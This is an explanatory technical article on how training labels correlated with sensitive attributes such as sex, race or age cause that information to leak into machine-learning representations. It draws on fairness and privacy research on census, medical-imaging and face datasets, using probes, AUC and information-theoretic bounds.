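# How a label correlated with a sensitive attribute leaks that attribute into learned representations

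## Representations, labels and sensitive attributes

Many machine-learning models first turn the input, such as one person's row in a census table, into a list of numbers called the representation, and then compute a prediction from those numbers. The representation can also reveal facts about the person that nobody trained the model to predict, such as their sex. Deleting the sex column does not reliably prevent this, because other columns correlate with sex. If the outcome that the model learns to predict also correlates with sex, the training itself pushes information about sex into the representation.

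In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained an income predictor whose representations leaked people's sex. They used Adult, a census table of 48,842 people that has long been a test case in fairness research. The network had to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from their age band, race, education, type of employer, occupation, marital status and place in the household. It did not receive their sex. Its AUC (explained below) was 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then froze the network and trained new classifiers to predict sex from its representations. Those classifiers scored 0.93, slightly higher than the network's own score for predicting income.

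Parikh and colleagues had removed half of the high-earning women from the data for this experiment to widen the income difference between the sexes. This change probably matters less than it seems to, because *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse* (2023) reports a score of 0.942 for predicting sex directly from the raw Adult data, without an income model. Most of the information about sex that the classifiers found was already in the other columns, and the network preserved it.

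Newer models also leak sensitive attributes into their representations. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested a small network that learns from many synthetic tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. On income data from Alabama, a classifier predicted people's gender, race or age group with an average score of 0.783 from the input columns and 0.746 from the network's representation, although the inputs did not include the attribute being predicted.

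### The parts and their names

Let x be the input and y the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. The model's encoder computes a representation z from x, and a classifier then computes the prediction from z alone. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) and most other work on the subject use this setup.

The letter s stands for the variable that the representation z should not reveal. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for removing it. Revealing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, can harm people, while a nuisance variable only hinders prediction. The hospital that produced a scan is a nuisance variable, since a model that picks up the quirks of one hospital's scanner will do worse on scans from elsewhere. The same methods apply to both kinds of variable, and both can correlate with the label, which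 makes them harder to remove. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, the hospital correlates with the diagnosis just as sex correlates with income.

A proxy is an input feature that partly predicts s, as occupation does for sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, and the base-rate gap is the difference between two groups' base rates.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict s from z after freezing the encoder. They usually report its AUC. For a probe that predicts sex, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.93 means the probe ranks 93% of such pairs correctly.

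Plain accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. In an earlier experiment on the Adult dataset, Boedi and Grabner (2021, *Learning to Ignore*) trained a network to predict income without the gender column, then retrained only its last layer to predict gender. The retrained layer identified 86% of the men and 25% of the women. Boedi and Grabner took this as a sign that the network still contained gender information, but the two figures average about 55%, barely better than chance. Even with the gender column among the inputs, the retrained layer identified only 46% of the women. Men make up two thirds of the dataset, so a classifier that labels every doubtful case male will identify few women, whatever the representation contains. The AUC does not depend on the classifier's decision threshold.

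### Two kinds of independence

"z should not reveal s" can mean two different things, and the difference matters whenever the groups have different base rates. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) gives these counts for a slightly smaller version of Adult:

| | $50,000 or less (y = 0) | More than $50,000 (y = 1) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
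| Men | 20,988 | 9,539 | 31% |
| Women | 13,026 | 1,669 | 11% |

Marginal independence means the representation z has the same distribution in every group, so p(z|s) = p(z), where s is the sensitive attribute. Someone who sees only z then learns nothing about s. Label-conditional independence means that, among people with the same label y, z has the same distribution in every group, so p(z|y,s) = p(z|y).

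Suppose an encoder were perfect and z were the label, 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. Within each income column of the table, men and women have the same z, so label-conditional independence holds exactly. Marginal independence fails, because z is 1 for 31% of the men and 11% of the women. An observer who guesses that a person with z = 1 is a man will be right 85% of the time.

To get marginal independence, the encoder would have to assign z = 1 at the same rate in both groups. If the men's values stayed the same, about 4,592 women would need z = 1, but only 1,669 women in the table are high earners, so the other 2,923 would have to be low earners. An observer who saw only z could then infer nothing about sex. But among low earners, z would be 1 for 22% of the women and none of the men, which violates label-conditional independence. Anyone who knew both income and z could tell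 that a low earner with z = 1 was a woman.

A constant representation z is independent of the sensitive attribute, both marginally and conditional on the label, but it carries no information about the label. When the label has two values and its base rate differs between groups, the same is true of any z that satisfies both conditions. Designers therefore have to choose between them, and Parikh and colleagues describe what each implies for a classifier that uses only z. Under marginal independence, the classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group, which is known as demographic parity. Under label-conditional independence, it makes errors at the same rates in every group, which is known as equalized odds.

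The two conditions also separate two sources of leakage. The label-only leak is what one can infer about s from the true label alone. The within-label leak is what one can infer about s from z among people who share a label. The label-only leak is small in the counts above, where guessing sex from income class gives an AUC of about 0.60 (for a yes-or-no label, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the base-rate gap). The income network of Parikh and colleagues leaked far more, and most of the leakage was within-label. Their best probe reached 0.99 among people in the same income class.

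Information theory measures such leaks in bits. The entropy of s, H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), measures uncertainty about s. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and sex in the table above has 0.91 bits because the groups are unequal. Mutual information, I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s|z), is the average reduction in uncertainty about s from knowing z. It is zero exactly when z and s are independent, a condition called marginal independence. Knowing the income label removes 0.037 bits of uncertainty about sex, about 4% of the total. Label-conditional independence is the condition I(z;s|y) = 0, where mutual information is computed within each label class and then averaged.

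### Where the aim and the word "leak" come from

The idea of removing s from a representation and keeping everything else goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues' *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They wanted an encoding that would "lose any information that can identify" membership of a protected group and retain as much other information as possible. Their method gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a fixed set of prototypes. Training minimised a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grew with any difference between the groups in the average probability of a prototype. This encourages marginal independence between z and s, for a z that takes only a few values. The second and third penalised poor reconstruction of x from z and wrong predictions of y. Where y and s correlate, the third penalty works against the first.

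Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, still define the field's goal this way. They divide it into effectiveness and harmlessness. An encoding is effective if it has lost the information about the sensitive attribute s that an ordinary model would have kept, and harmless if it has lost nothing useful for predicting the label.

Louizos and colleagues pursued the same goal with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The model starts from a prior p(z), the distribution assumed for representations z before any data is observed, which is normally a standard bell curve in each dimension. A decoder p(x|z) turns any z into a distribution over possible inputs. An encoder turns each input x into a posterior q(z|x), a bell curve with its own centre and width, whereas an ordinary autoencoder turns x into a single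 point.

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real data. Computing that means averaging over every possible z, which is impractical, so training maximises a lower bound on it:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x).

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can recover x from z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior for this input has moved from the prior. It is zero if the two coincide, but then z carries no information about x for the decoder to use. Training balances the two terms, so z holds the information that improves reconstruction by more than it increases the divergence.

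Louizos and colleagues supplied the sensitive attribute s to both networks, making the encoder q(z|x,s) and the decoder p(x|z,s). Because the decoder receives s separately, the representation z does not have to encode it. The model also assumes that z and s are independent, since every group shares one prior, but the trained encoder may violate that assumption. Any violation would appear in the aggregate posterior q(z|s), the average of the individual posteriors over everyone in a group. Louizos and colleagues pointed out that when the label y correlates with s, information about s can "leak" into this average, and their variational fair autoencoder adds a penalty to counter it.

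### Who is exposed

Kenfack and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts clients' incomes under rules that forbid it to disadvantage anyone because of gender. A bank that has deleted the gender column may believe it has complied, even though its model still uses numbers that encode gender. Deleting the column therefore does not prove that the bank treats its clients fairly. The encoding alone is not evidence enough of unfair treatment, however. Parikh and colleagues stress that a representation can contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal group membership, because those features differ between groups.

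Leakage matters more when a representation is shared outside the organisation that computed it. In the scheme Zemel and colleagues proposed, an impartial party builds the encoder, and vendors receive only the representation z, from which they can build any classifier they like. Zemel and colleagues also wanted others to be able to reuse z for new prediction tasks. If z leaks the sensitive attribute, every vendor that receives it can discriminate, deliberately or not.

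Hospitals can now end up in a similar position without planning to. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that summarise patients' notes. Such a system may store the vectors it computes from each note and pass them on for search, monitoring or audit. A contractor can then handle the vectors without permission to read the notes. Liu and colleagues showed that probes could recover a patient's recorded race from these vectors, although the prompt included the clinical narrative but not the race field.

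How accurately a classifier can predict a patient's sex depends partly on the kind of data. Jones and Glocker report that classifiers trained directly on images predict sex with an AUC of at least 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from retinal photographs. The encoder also matters. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compared five general-purpose models for brain scans, none of which was trained to predict sex. On one set of scans, a classifier using the representations predicted sex correctly 68% of the time with one model and 91% with another, averaged over the two sexes. When a hospital shares such representations instead of the scans, its choice of model therefore greatly affects how much it reveals about its patients' sex.

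## What deleting the attribute from the inputs leaves behind

The simplest way to keep a model from using a sensitive attribute is to delete its column. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines as excluding every protected attribute from the decision process. Under US law, a decision driven by race, sex or a stand-in for them is disparate treatment. Lenders usually guard against this by building models without the protected attributes, according to Sharma (2026) in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

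Deleting the sensitive attribute removes one column from the input x and leaves every proxy in place. In Adult, the "relationship" column records each person's place in the household. Sharma counted 19,716 people listed as "Husband", about 40% of the dataset, and practically all of them are men. Of the 2,331 people listed as "Wife", 99.9% are women. Knowing only whether someone is listed as a husband removes about 0.32 of the 0.91 bits of uncertainty about their sex, nearly nine times as much as knowing their income class. The income network of Parikh and colleagues received this column, so it could infer much about a person's sex without the sex column.

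Other proxies are harder to spot. Only 242 people in Adult work in private household service, but 94% of them are women. Because so few people hold this job, its correlation with sex across the whole dataset is only 0.09, but a flexible model can still treat them differently. Several columns together can also reveal an attribute that none of them reveals alone. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and gives the example of advertisers who use months of someone's online activity. That history may reveal the person's sexual preference even if nobody knows which parts of it do.

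In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured all the proxies in a dataset together by training classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute s from the remaining inputs. The AUC was 0.935 for sex in Adult but only 0.68 for race in a census dataset on employment, so deleting s hides it much better in some datasets than in others.

These figures also limit what a representation can leak. The encoder computes z from x, so z cannot contain more information about s than x does. This follows from the general theorem that processing data never makes two groups easier to tell apart, which Zhao and Gordon (2019) use in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. An encoder could discard the information about s but often does not, for two reasons. First, s shapes the input, so a detailed description of x preserves s whatever the label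 is (the input route). Second, training on a correlated label rewards the encoder for keeping proxies of s (the label route).

### The input route

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, used "overlearning" to mean that a model learns to recognise attributes its task does not require. They trained a small network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then trained a probe to infer race from the network's last layer. The probe was right 62% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have scored 43%. Gender and race were almost unrelated in these photographs, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.035.

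In a further test, Song and Shmatikov removed even that small correlation by training a separate gender classifier for each of four races, using only faces of that race. They then ran new faces of all four races through each network. Probes inferred race from the resulting representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as well as before. A correlation between the gender label and race cannot explain this, because race did not vary within each network's training data.

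A gender classifier's representations can also reveal who is in the picture. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate classifier on another collection of photographs, showing 500 people. A probe trained on its representations identified the person in 34% of cases, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Identity is correlated with gender, because knowing who someone is determines the gender label, although Song and Shmatikov treat the two as uncorrelated. But knowing the gender could at most double the success rate of guessing, to less than 3%, so the label accounts for little of this leak.

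They also tested ordinary deletion on the medical records of about 55,000 patients. They removed age from the inputs and trained a network to predict whether a patient's score on an index of mortality risk was above zero. A probe then identified the correct age band, out of nine, for 33% of patients, compared with 16% for guessing. Age correlates with the risk score, so both routes may have contributed.

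A network trained to recognise gender may keep information about race, which its task does not need, because it cannot recognise gender without generic features that also serve for recognising race. Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained on gender with networks trained on the sensitive attribute, and found that their early layers learned very similar features, very early in training. They suspected that varied training data make a network more likely to learn such generic features. A gender classifier trained on images of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people, which fits their explanation but does not prove it.

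The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, but the larger, newer brain-scan models described earlier also revealed an attribute they weren't trained to predict.

When a method learns without labels, any leak of the sensitive attribute must come through the inputs. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, studied self-organising maps, which arrange many prototype records on a grid. For each real record, the algorithm finds the most similar prototype and adjusts it and its grid neighbours to be slightly more like that record, so neighbouring prototypes come to resemble each other. Bingham and colleagues then described each person by three numbers: the two grid coordinates of the nearest prototype and the person's distance from it.

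The researchers withheld people's ages and tested whether this distance still put people in order of age. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For answers to 22 questions about ethics in the World Values Survey, the correlation with age ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. On a US census table, it was 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains, even though the researchers had deleted both the attribute and every column whose correlation with it exceeded 0.3, which left 25 of the original 40 columns. Five other unsupervised methods, including principal component analysis and autoencoders, reached at most 0.44 on any of these tasks, even when the researchers searched for the best direction in each representation.

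The size of the map's advantage needs replication. Principal component analysis can keep everything in the 22 answers that a linear method could use, but its best score was only 0.44. For a single number to reach 0.85 without access to anyone's age, the relationship between the answers and age would have to be strongly nonlinear. Bingham and colleagues compared the map only with other unsupervised methods, not with a nonlinear model trained to predict age, which would show how well the answers can predict it. Changing the map's learning rate also moved the Canadian result between 0.62 and 0.85. But even the 0.44 from a standard method shows that a representation can order people partly by age without using labels or ages.

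Autoencoders are especially prone to this kind of leak because they are trained to keep whatever helps rebuild x. Some methods, such as that of Louizos and colleagues, therefore give s to the decoder instead of deleting it. For example, an autoencoder that reproduces the "relationship" column in Adult has to record in z whether "Husband" or "Wife" applies, unless the decoder also receives the person's sex. In that case, z only has to record that the person is a married partner, and the decoder can use sex to determine which. This removes one reason for z to encode s, but training a classifier to predict a correlated label from z can create another.

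### The label route

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain how a model can treat groups differently without receiving s. For any input x,

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,s) p(s|x), summed over the groups s.

When s is not among the inputs, the model is trained to approximate p(y|x) = Σ_s p(y|x,s) p(s|x). This is an average of the predictions one would make if one knew the person's group, p(y|x,s), weighted by the probability of each group given the input, p(s|x). Guessing the group doesn't help if these predictions are the same for every group, but if they differ, any proxy that sharpens the guess improves the average, and training favours an encoder that uses it.

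Suppose doctors miss a quarter of the sick patients in group B but none in group A, and the training labels contain these mistakes. Among scans that indicate a true 60% chance of disease, 60% have a positive label in group A and 45% in group B. If scans reveal the group, the model learns both rates, and with a cut-off of 50% it reports disease for these scans in group A but not in group B. If scans reveal nothing about the group and the groups are equally large, the model predicts 52.5% for these scans in both groups and reports disease in both. The prediction drops below the cut-off only when the scan makes it more than two-thirds likely that the patient is in group B.

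Jones and colleagues call the degree to which inputs reveal the group "subgroup separability". They measured it by training classifiers to predict the group from medical images, and averaged the AUC over ten runs:

| Type of image | Dataset | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal (fundus) photograph | PAPILA | Sex | 0.642 |
| Skin photograph | HAM10000 | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin photograph | HAM10000 | Age | 0.803 |
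| Retinal (fundus) photograph | PAPILA | Age | 0.812 |
| Skin photograph | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type | 0.891 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Age | 0.920 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Age | 0.930 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Race | 0.936 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Race | 0.951 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Sex | 0.980 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Sex | 0.986 |

The figures for retinal photographs may be low partly because PAPILA contains only 420 images. Separability here measures what a classifier learned from a particular dataset, and a classifier trained on more images might learn more.

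Next, Jones and colleagues corrupted the training labels by relabelling as healthy a random 25% of the sick people in one group of each dataset. This created a strong correlation between label and group where there had been little. In CheXpert, about 92% of the men and 91% of the women originally had a positive label, and the relabelling would have cut the women's share to about 68%. For each row of the table, the researchers trained ten disease classifiers on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on uncorrupted labels.

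Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. The model had to use the same rule for everyone, so the other group's correct labels mostly made up for the mislabelled group's wrong ones. At higher separability, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group and was largely unchanged for the other, except for sex in MIMIC, where both groups lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues believe the model learned a separate rule for each sex there, leaving fewer examples for each rule.

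To test what the networks had encoded, they also froze each one and retrained its last layer to predict the group. Among networks trained on corrupted labels, the easier the group was to predict from the images, the easier it was to predict from the representation. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two. This is good evidence that the attribute leaks through the labels, because the images were the same and only the labels differed.

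The networks with the original labels may still have encoded information about the group. The test was for a trend across eleven cases, and a leak can exist without one. Retraining a single layer is also a weaker test than Song and Shmatikov's probes, which had two hidden layers.

Jones and Glocker divide an image into features caused by the disease and features that encode the group. They assume that an ordinary encoder keeps exactly the information that helps it predict the label. On that assumption, z is independent of s if and only if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known, so s can enter z only through the label. The same assumption supports their later argument that removing s is futile when test data resemble training data. The single-race experiment shows that real networks can violate this assumption.

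Labels can also leak a sensitive attribute in tabular data. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, then trained a logistic regression without the sex column. They measured the share of real high earners the model identified. The gap between men and women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, and to 55 points when they relabelled all the high-earning women. In the employment data, where proxies for race are weak, relabelling 20% of the employed people in the minority group left the gap between racial groups at 5 points. Relabelling all of them raised it to 9, which was not statistically significant.

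Those two datasets differ in other ways, including the size of the minority group, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within each dataset. They repeatedly removed the column most correlated with s and retrained the model. As the remaining columns became less predictive of s, the corrupted labels widened the gap less.

### What deletion does achieve

If s is an input, the weights p(s|x) are 0 and 1, and the model can use a separate rule for each group. Deleting s moves the weights away from 0 and 1 only as far as the proxies allow, which is not very far for sex in Adult. For race in the employment data, or sex in a small set of retinal photographs, deletion removes most of the information about the attribute that a model could have used. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) similarly concludes that unawareness reduces explicit bias but leaves indirect discrimination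 through proxies possible.

Even where deletion works well, it does not repair biased labels. Jones and colleagues point out that when a model cannot tell the groups apart, errors in one group's labels affect its predictions for everyone. The damage was too small to detect in their experiments because the mislabelled images were a small share of the total. With more of them, accuracy would fall in all groups together, so comparing groups would not reveal the problem.

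An organisation can also delete the proxies, though this can weaken the model's predictions. In Californian census data, Sharma found that about 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12% overall. Dropping the education column lowered the AUC of an income classifier from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma proposes adjusting such columns instead of dropping them. Sharma's employer, a lending company, has applied for patents on the technique. Sharma acknowledges that neither approach deals with columns that reveal the attribute only in combination.

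Deletion has a practical advantage over methods that need s as an input, because the model can make predictions for people whose race or sex nobody recorded, as is normal in US lending. But a lender needs the missing attribute to test whether its model still encodes it, and often has to estimate people's race from their surnames and addresses.

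## How the label brings the attribute back

Suppose an encoder kept only what helps it predict income, and its representation z had the same distribution for men and women within each income class. z would still reveal something about sex, because it has to separate high earners from low earners, and a larger share of men are high earners. The size of this leak depends on the base-rate gap and on how well z separates the two classes.

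### Splitting the difference between two groups

Take two groups, a and b, with base rates p_a and p_b, and any number that one can compute from z, such as a single coordinate or a yes-or-no decision. Let m(1,a) be the average of that number among people in group a with a positive label, m(0,a) the average among those with a negative label, and likewise for group b. Each group's overall average is then a weighted mean:

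average in a = p_a × m(1,a) + (1 − p_a) × m(0,a)

average in b = p_b × m(1,b) + (1 − p_b) × m(0,b)

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, subtract the second line from the first. It helps to imagine group b with group a's base rate, which would give it an average of p_a × m(1,b) + (1 − p_a) × m(0,b). Adding and subtracting this quantity and regrouping gives

difference between the groups = p_a × [m(1,a) − m(1,b)] + (1 − p_a) × [m(0,a) − m(0,b)] + (p_a − p_b) × [m(1,b) − m(0,b)].

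The first two terms compare people who share a label, so they measure within-label differences. The last one, the label term, multiplies the base-rate gap by the distance between positives and negatives in group b. It remains even when the within-label differences are zero. It disappears only if the base rates are equal, which is a fact about the population, or if z does not separate positives from negatives, which would make z useless for prediction.

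The same identity holds for whole distributions. Matsui Smola and Smola apply it to the averages of a set of features of z large enough that two distributions with the same averages must be identical, then derive how much predictive signal fair features can keep. Parikh and colleagues reach the label term by writing p(z|s) as a mixture of one distribution for positives and one for negatives, weighted by the base rate. If both groups share these two distributions, p(z|s) can differ between the groups only through the base rate.

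The terms can also cancel. In the earlier example of marginal independence, z was 1 for 22% of low-earning women and for no low-earning men. That within-label difference lowers the men's average z relative to the women's by 15.4 percentage points, and the label term raises it by the same amount. An encoder that achieves marginal independence therefore keeps the label's contribution and offsets it with an equal and opposite difference between people with the same label.

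For a yes-or-no decision, the averages are familiar rates. Among positives, the average is the true-positive rate, the share that the classifier correctly selects. Among negatives it is the false-positive rate, the share that it selects by mistake. Zhao and Gordon give base rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women in Adult. Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for both sexes:

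| | Selected high earners | Selected low earners | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.310 × 0.6 = 18.6% | 0.690 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 22.1% |
| Women | 0.113 × 0.6 = 6.8% | 0.887 × 0.05 = 4.4% | 11.2% |

The classifier selects men and women in the same income class at the same rate, but overall it selects men 10.8 percentage points more often. This gap equals the label term, which is the difference in base rates between men and women (0.197) times the difference in selection rates between the two income classes (0.55). A better classifier would widen the gap, up to 19.7 points if it made no mistakes.

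Real networks usually also treat groups differently within the same label. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary network on Adult that selected men 18.9 percentage points more often than women. For the difference in income labels alone to produce that gap, the network's true-positive rate would have to exceed its false-positive rate by 0.96. A classifier with those rates would misclassify at most 3% of people, but this network misclassified 15.7%. It must therefore have treated men and women in the same income class differently.

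### What the true label alone reveals

In the earlier case, z is the true label itself, so there is no within-label leak. Women make up 32.7% of Adult, but 15% of people with z = 1 and 38% of people with z = 0.

A test that reports accuracy would miss this leak. Men are the majority in both income classes, so the best guess is "man" whatever z is, and it is right 67.3% of the time. If the dataset held equal numbers of men and women, the best rule would be to guess "woman" for low earners and "man" for high earners, which would be right 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The label is equally strong evidence of sex in both cases, but when the groups are this unequal it is too weak to change the best guess.

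The AUC shows the leak either way, and a simple formula predicts it when z is an imperfect guide to the label. If z reveals nothing about s beyond what it reveals about y, the best probe ranks people by their probability of having a positive label. Consider a random pair with one person from each group. When both have the same label, the probe does no better than chance. When their labels differ, it ranks the pair correctly as often as z lets a classifier separate positives from negatives, provided the positive one comes from the group with the higher base rate. In pairs where the positive one comes from the other group, the same skill counts against it. Averaging over all pairs gives

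AUC for s = 0.5 + base-rate gap × (AUC for y − 0.5).

Parikh and colleagues trained encoders to match the distribution of z across groups within each label, which should remove most leakage except what comes through the label itself. On the Adult dataset with half of the high-earning women removed, the base-rate gap is about 25 points and the encoder's AUC for income was 0.86, so the formula predicts an AUC of 0.59 for sex. Their best probe reached 0.62, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary network. The result may be higher than predicted because the matching was imperfect, as a probe still scored 0.55 among people with the same label.

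They also tested COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labelled by whether they reoffended, after removing three quarters of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. The gap in base rates was then 35 points, and the AUC for the label was 0.70. The formula gives 0.57, and the best probe scored 0.58. On both datasets, most of the leak that remained after matching was unavoidable given the base rates.

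Because of the label term, the leak depends on the population as well as the encoder. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, matched within each label, and then evaluated the same models on data with increasingly large base-rate gaps. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 1 to 32 points, while differences in error rates stayed at 5 points or less. An encoder that shows almost no leak among one hospital's patients could therefore show one in a population where one sex has the disease more often.

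### How a correlated label adds to the within-label leak

Base rates explain only part of what ordinary networks leak. When Parikh and colleagues equalised the base rates in COMPAS, which sets the label term to zero, a probe still scored 0.64 on an ordinary network's representations. It scored 0.68 when they removed half the positives from one group.

A correlated label can also increase the within-label leak, through the label route described earlier. To isolate this effect, one can train on data in which y and s correlate and probe on data in which they do not. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) did this with three kinds of image in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In their most skewed set of chest X-rays, 4,975 of the 5,000 images with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. They also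 trained networks on balanced or nearly balanced data. They then used logistic regression to predict sex from the layer just before each network's output layer, on test images where both sexes had the condition equally often.

| Images and label | Network | AUC for sex, skewed training data | AUC for sex, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond hair | ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Faces, blond hair | InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
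| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's disease | ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The correlation made a clear difference in one case out of five. For InceptionV3 on chest X-rays, the AUC fell steadily as Achara and colleagues weakened the correlation by adding more exceptions. For the brain scans, the AUC dropped slightly overall, but it rose and fell by similar amounts between neighbouring settings, so the drop may be noise. For faces, the AUC barely changed.

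All five networks leaked sex after balanced training, so neither the label term nor a correlated training label could have caused the leak. Their starting weights, trained on everyday photographs, already supplied many generic features.

Correlation may also change how prominently a representation encodes the attribute. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studied networks that outline objects in images, with the type of background as the attribute. It reports that when label and background had a correlation of 0.95 in training, a probe could predict the background from a few main components of the features computed for the object itself. A later classifier can more easily pick up an attribute encoded in the main directions of a representation, even if the total amount of information about it has hardly changed.

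### A minimum leak in bits

Information theory gives a floor for the leak that does not depend on the encoder. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, derived it for nuisance variables. They wanted classifiers that work on new users or new styles of picture, so s was the user or the style. Their derivation has three steps:

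H(s|z) ≤ H(s,y|z) = H(y|z) + H(s|y,z) ≤ H(y|z) + H(s|y).

The uncertainty about s cannot exceed the uncertainty about s and y together. That joint uncertainty splits into the uncertainty about y and the uncertainty about s once y is known. Finally, dropping z from the things one knows cannot reduce the average uncertainty about s. Subtracting both ends from H(s) turns the result into a statement about leakage:

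I(s;z) ≥ I(s;y) − H(y|z).

If the representation z determines the label y, then H(y|z) is zero, and anyone who has z can recover y and everything y reveals about the sensitive attribute s. The representation therefore leaks at least as much about s as the label does. Each bit of uncertainty about y that remains given z lowers this guaranteed minimum by one bit.

Akuzawa and colleagues conclude that if I(s;y) exceeds H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label y that remains after seeing the whole input x, no encoder can produce a representation z that is fully independent of the sensitive attribute s and also allows the best possible prediction of y. They used this result to design a training method that aims to leave in z exactly as much information about s as y carries.

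One example is WISDM, a dataset in which phone sensors record people walking, jogging, climbing stairs, sitting or standing. Some unathletic participants avoided the strenuous activities, and the researchers added other activities only after the first participants had finished. The activity therefore gives some information about who the person is. The mutual information between activity and user was 0.181, the highest among the real datasets tested. For pictures in four artistic styles it ranged from 0.023 to 0.131, depending on which style was held out, and for emotional speech from 0.005 to 0.120.

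Whether these values are large enough to force a conflict depends on H(y|x), which nobody knows exactly. Akuzawa and colleagues expect it to be close to zero where labels contain few errors. That is reasonable for telling jogging from sitting, since the sensor data leave little doubt about which one a person is doing.

It is not reasonable to assume that z predicts income almost perfectly. In Adult, I(s;y) is about 0.037 bits. For a label with two values, H(y|z) is at least twice the error rate of the best classifier that uses z. Zhao and Gordon's network had an error rate of 15.7%, so if no classifier using its representation could do much better, H(y|z) is at least about 0.31 bits. The lower bound on the leak, I(s;y) − H(y|z), is then negative, which is uninformative because a leak is never negative. The bound could be positive on Adult only if z predicted income with an error rate below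 1.9%, far lower than these models achieve.

A classifier can leak the attribute even when the bound is empty. The classifier in the table above, with rates of 0.6 and 0.05 for both sexes, leaks about 0.013 bits about sex through its yes-or-no decisions. The inequality doesn't capture this leak because it allows for the worst case, in which all the remaining uncertainty about y hides information about s. For data as noisy as Adult, the decomposition is more useful because it gives the label's exact contribution at any level of accuracy.

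When z has no within-label leak, it can reveal s only through y, so it cannot leak more about s than y does.

### Leaks about attributes nobody chose

So far s has been one variable, chosen in advance. But people who send a company representations of their photographs, instead of the photographs, may want to prevent every inference beyond the one use they agreed to. In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its job requires. Several researchers had proposed applying this principle to representations, so that z would contain only what the task needs. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) defined this goal precisely and showed when it cannot be achieved.

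They start from the premise that nobody can hide what the label reveals about s. They define the "fundamental leakage" about s as the probability that the best guess of s from the true label is correct. This is the label-only leak measured by accuracy, so it has the blind spot described above. For sex in Adult, it is 67.3%, the same as the accuracy of the best guess made without the label.

In LFWA+, a collection of face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, and the "attractive" label slightly improved guesses of gender. Stadler and colleagues point out that someone who agrees to let an app rate their attractiveness may not expect to disclose their gender. They suggest that companies measure this leakage for especially sensitive attributes and tell users the result.

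A representation then satisfies their version of least privilege, with tolerance γ, if for every possible attribute s

Pr[correct guess of s from z and y] ≤ 2^γ × Pr[correct guess of s from y].

When γ = 0, z adds no information about any attribute once the label is known. An encoder can achieve this if the input fully determines the label, by computing y and outputting it as z.

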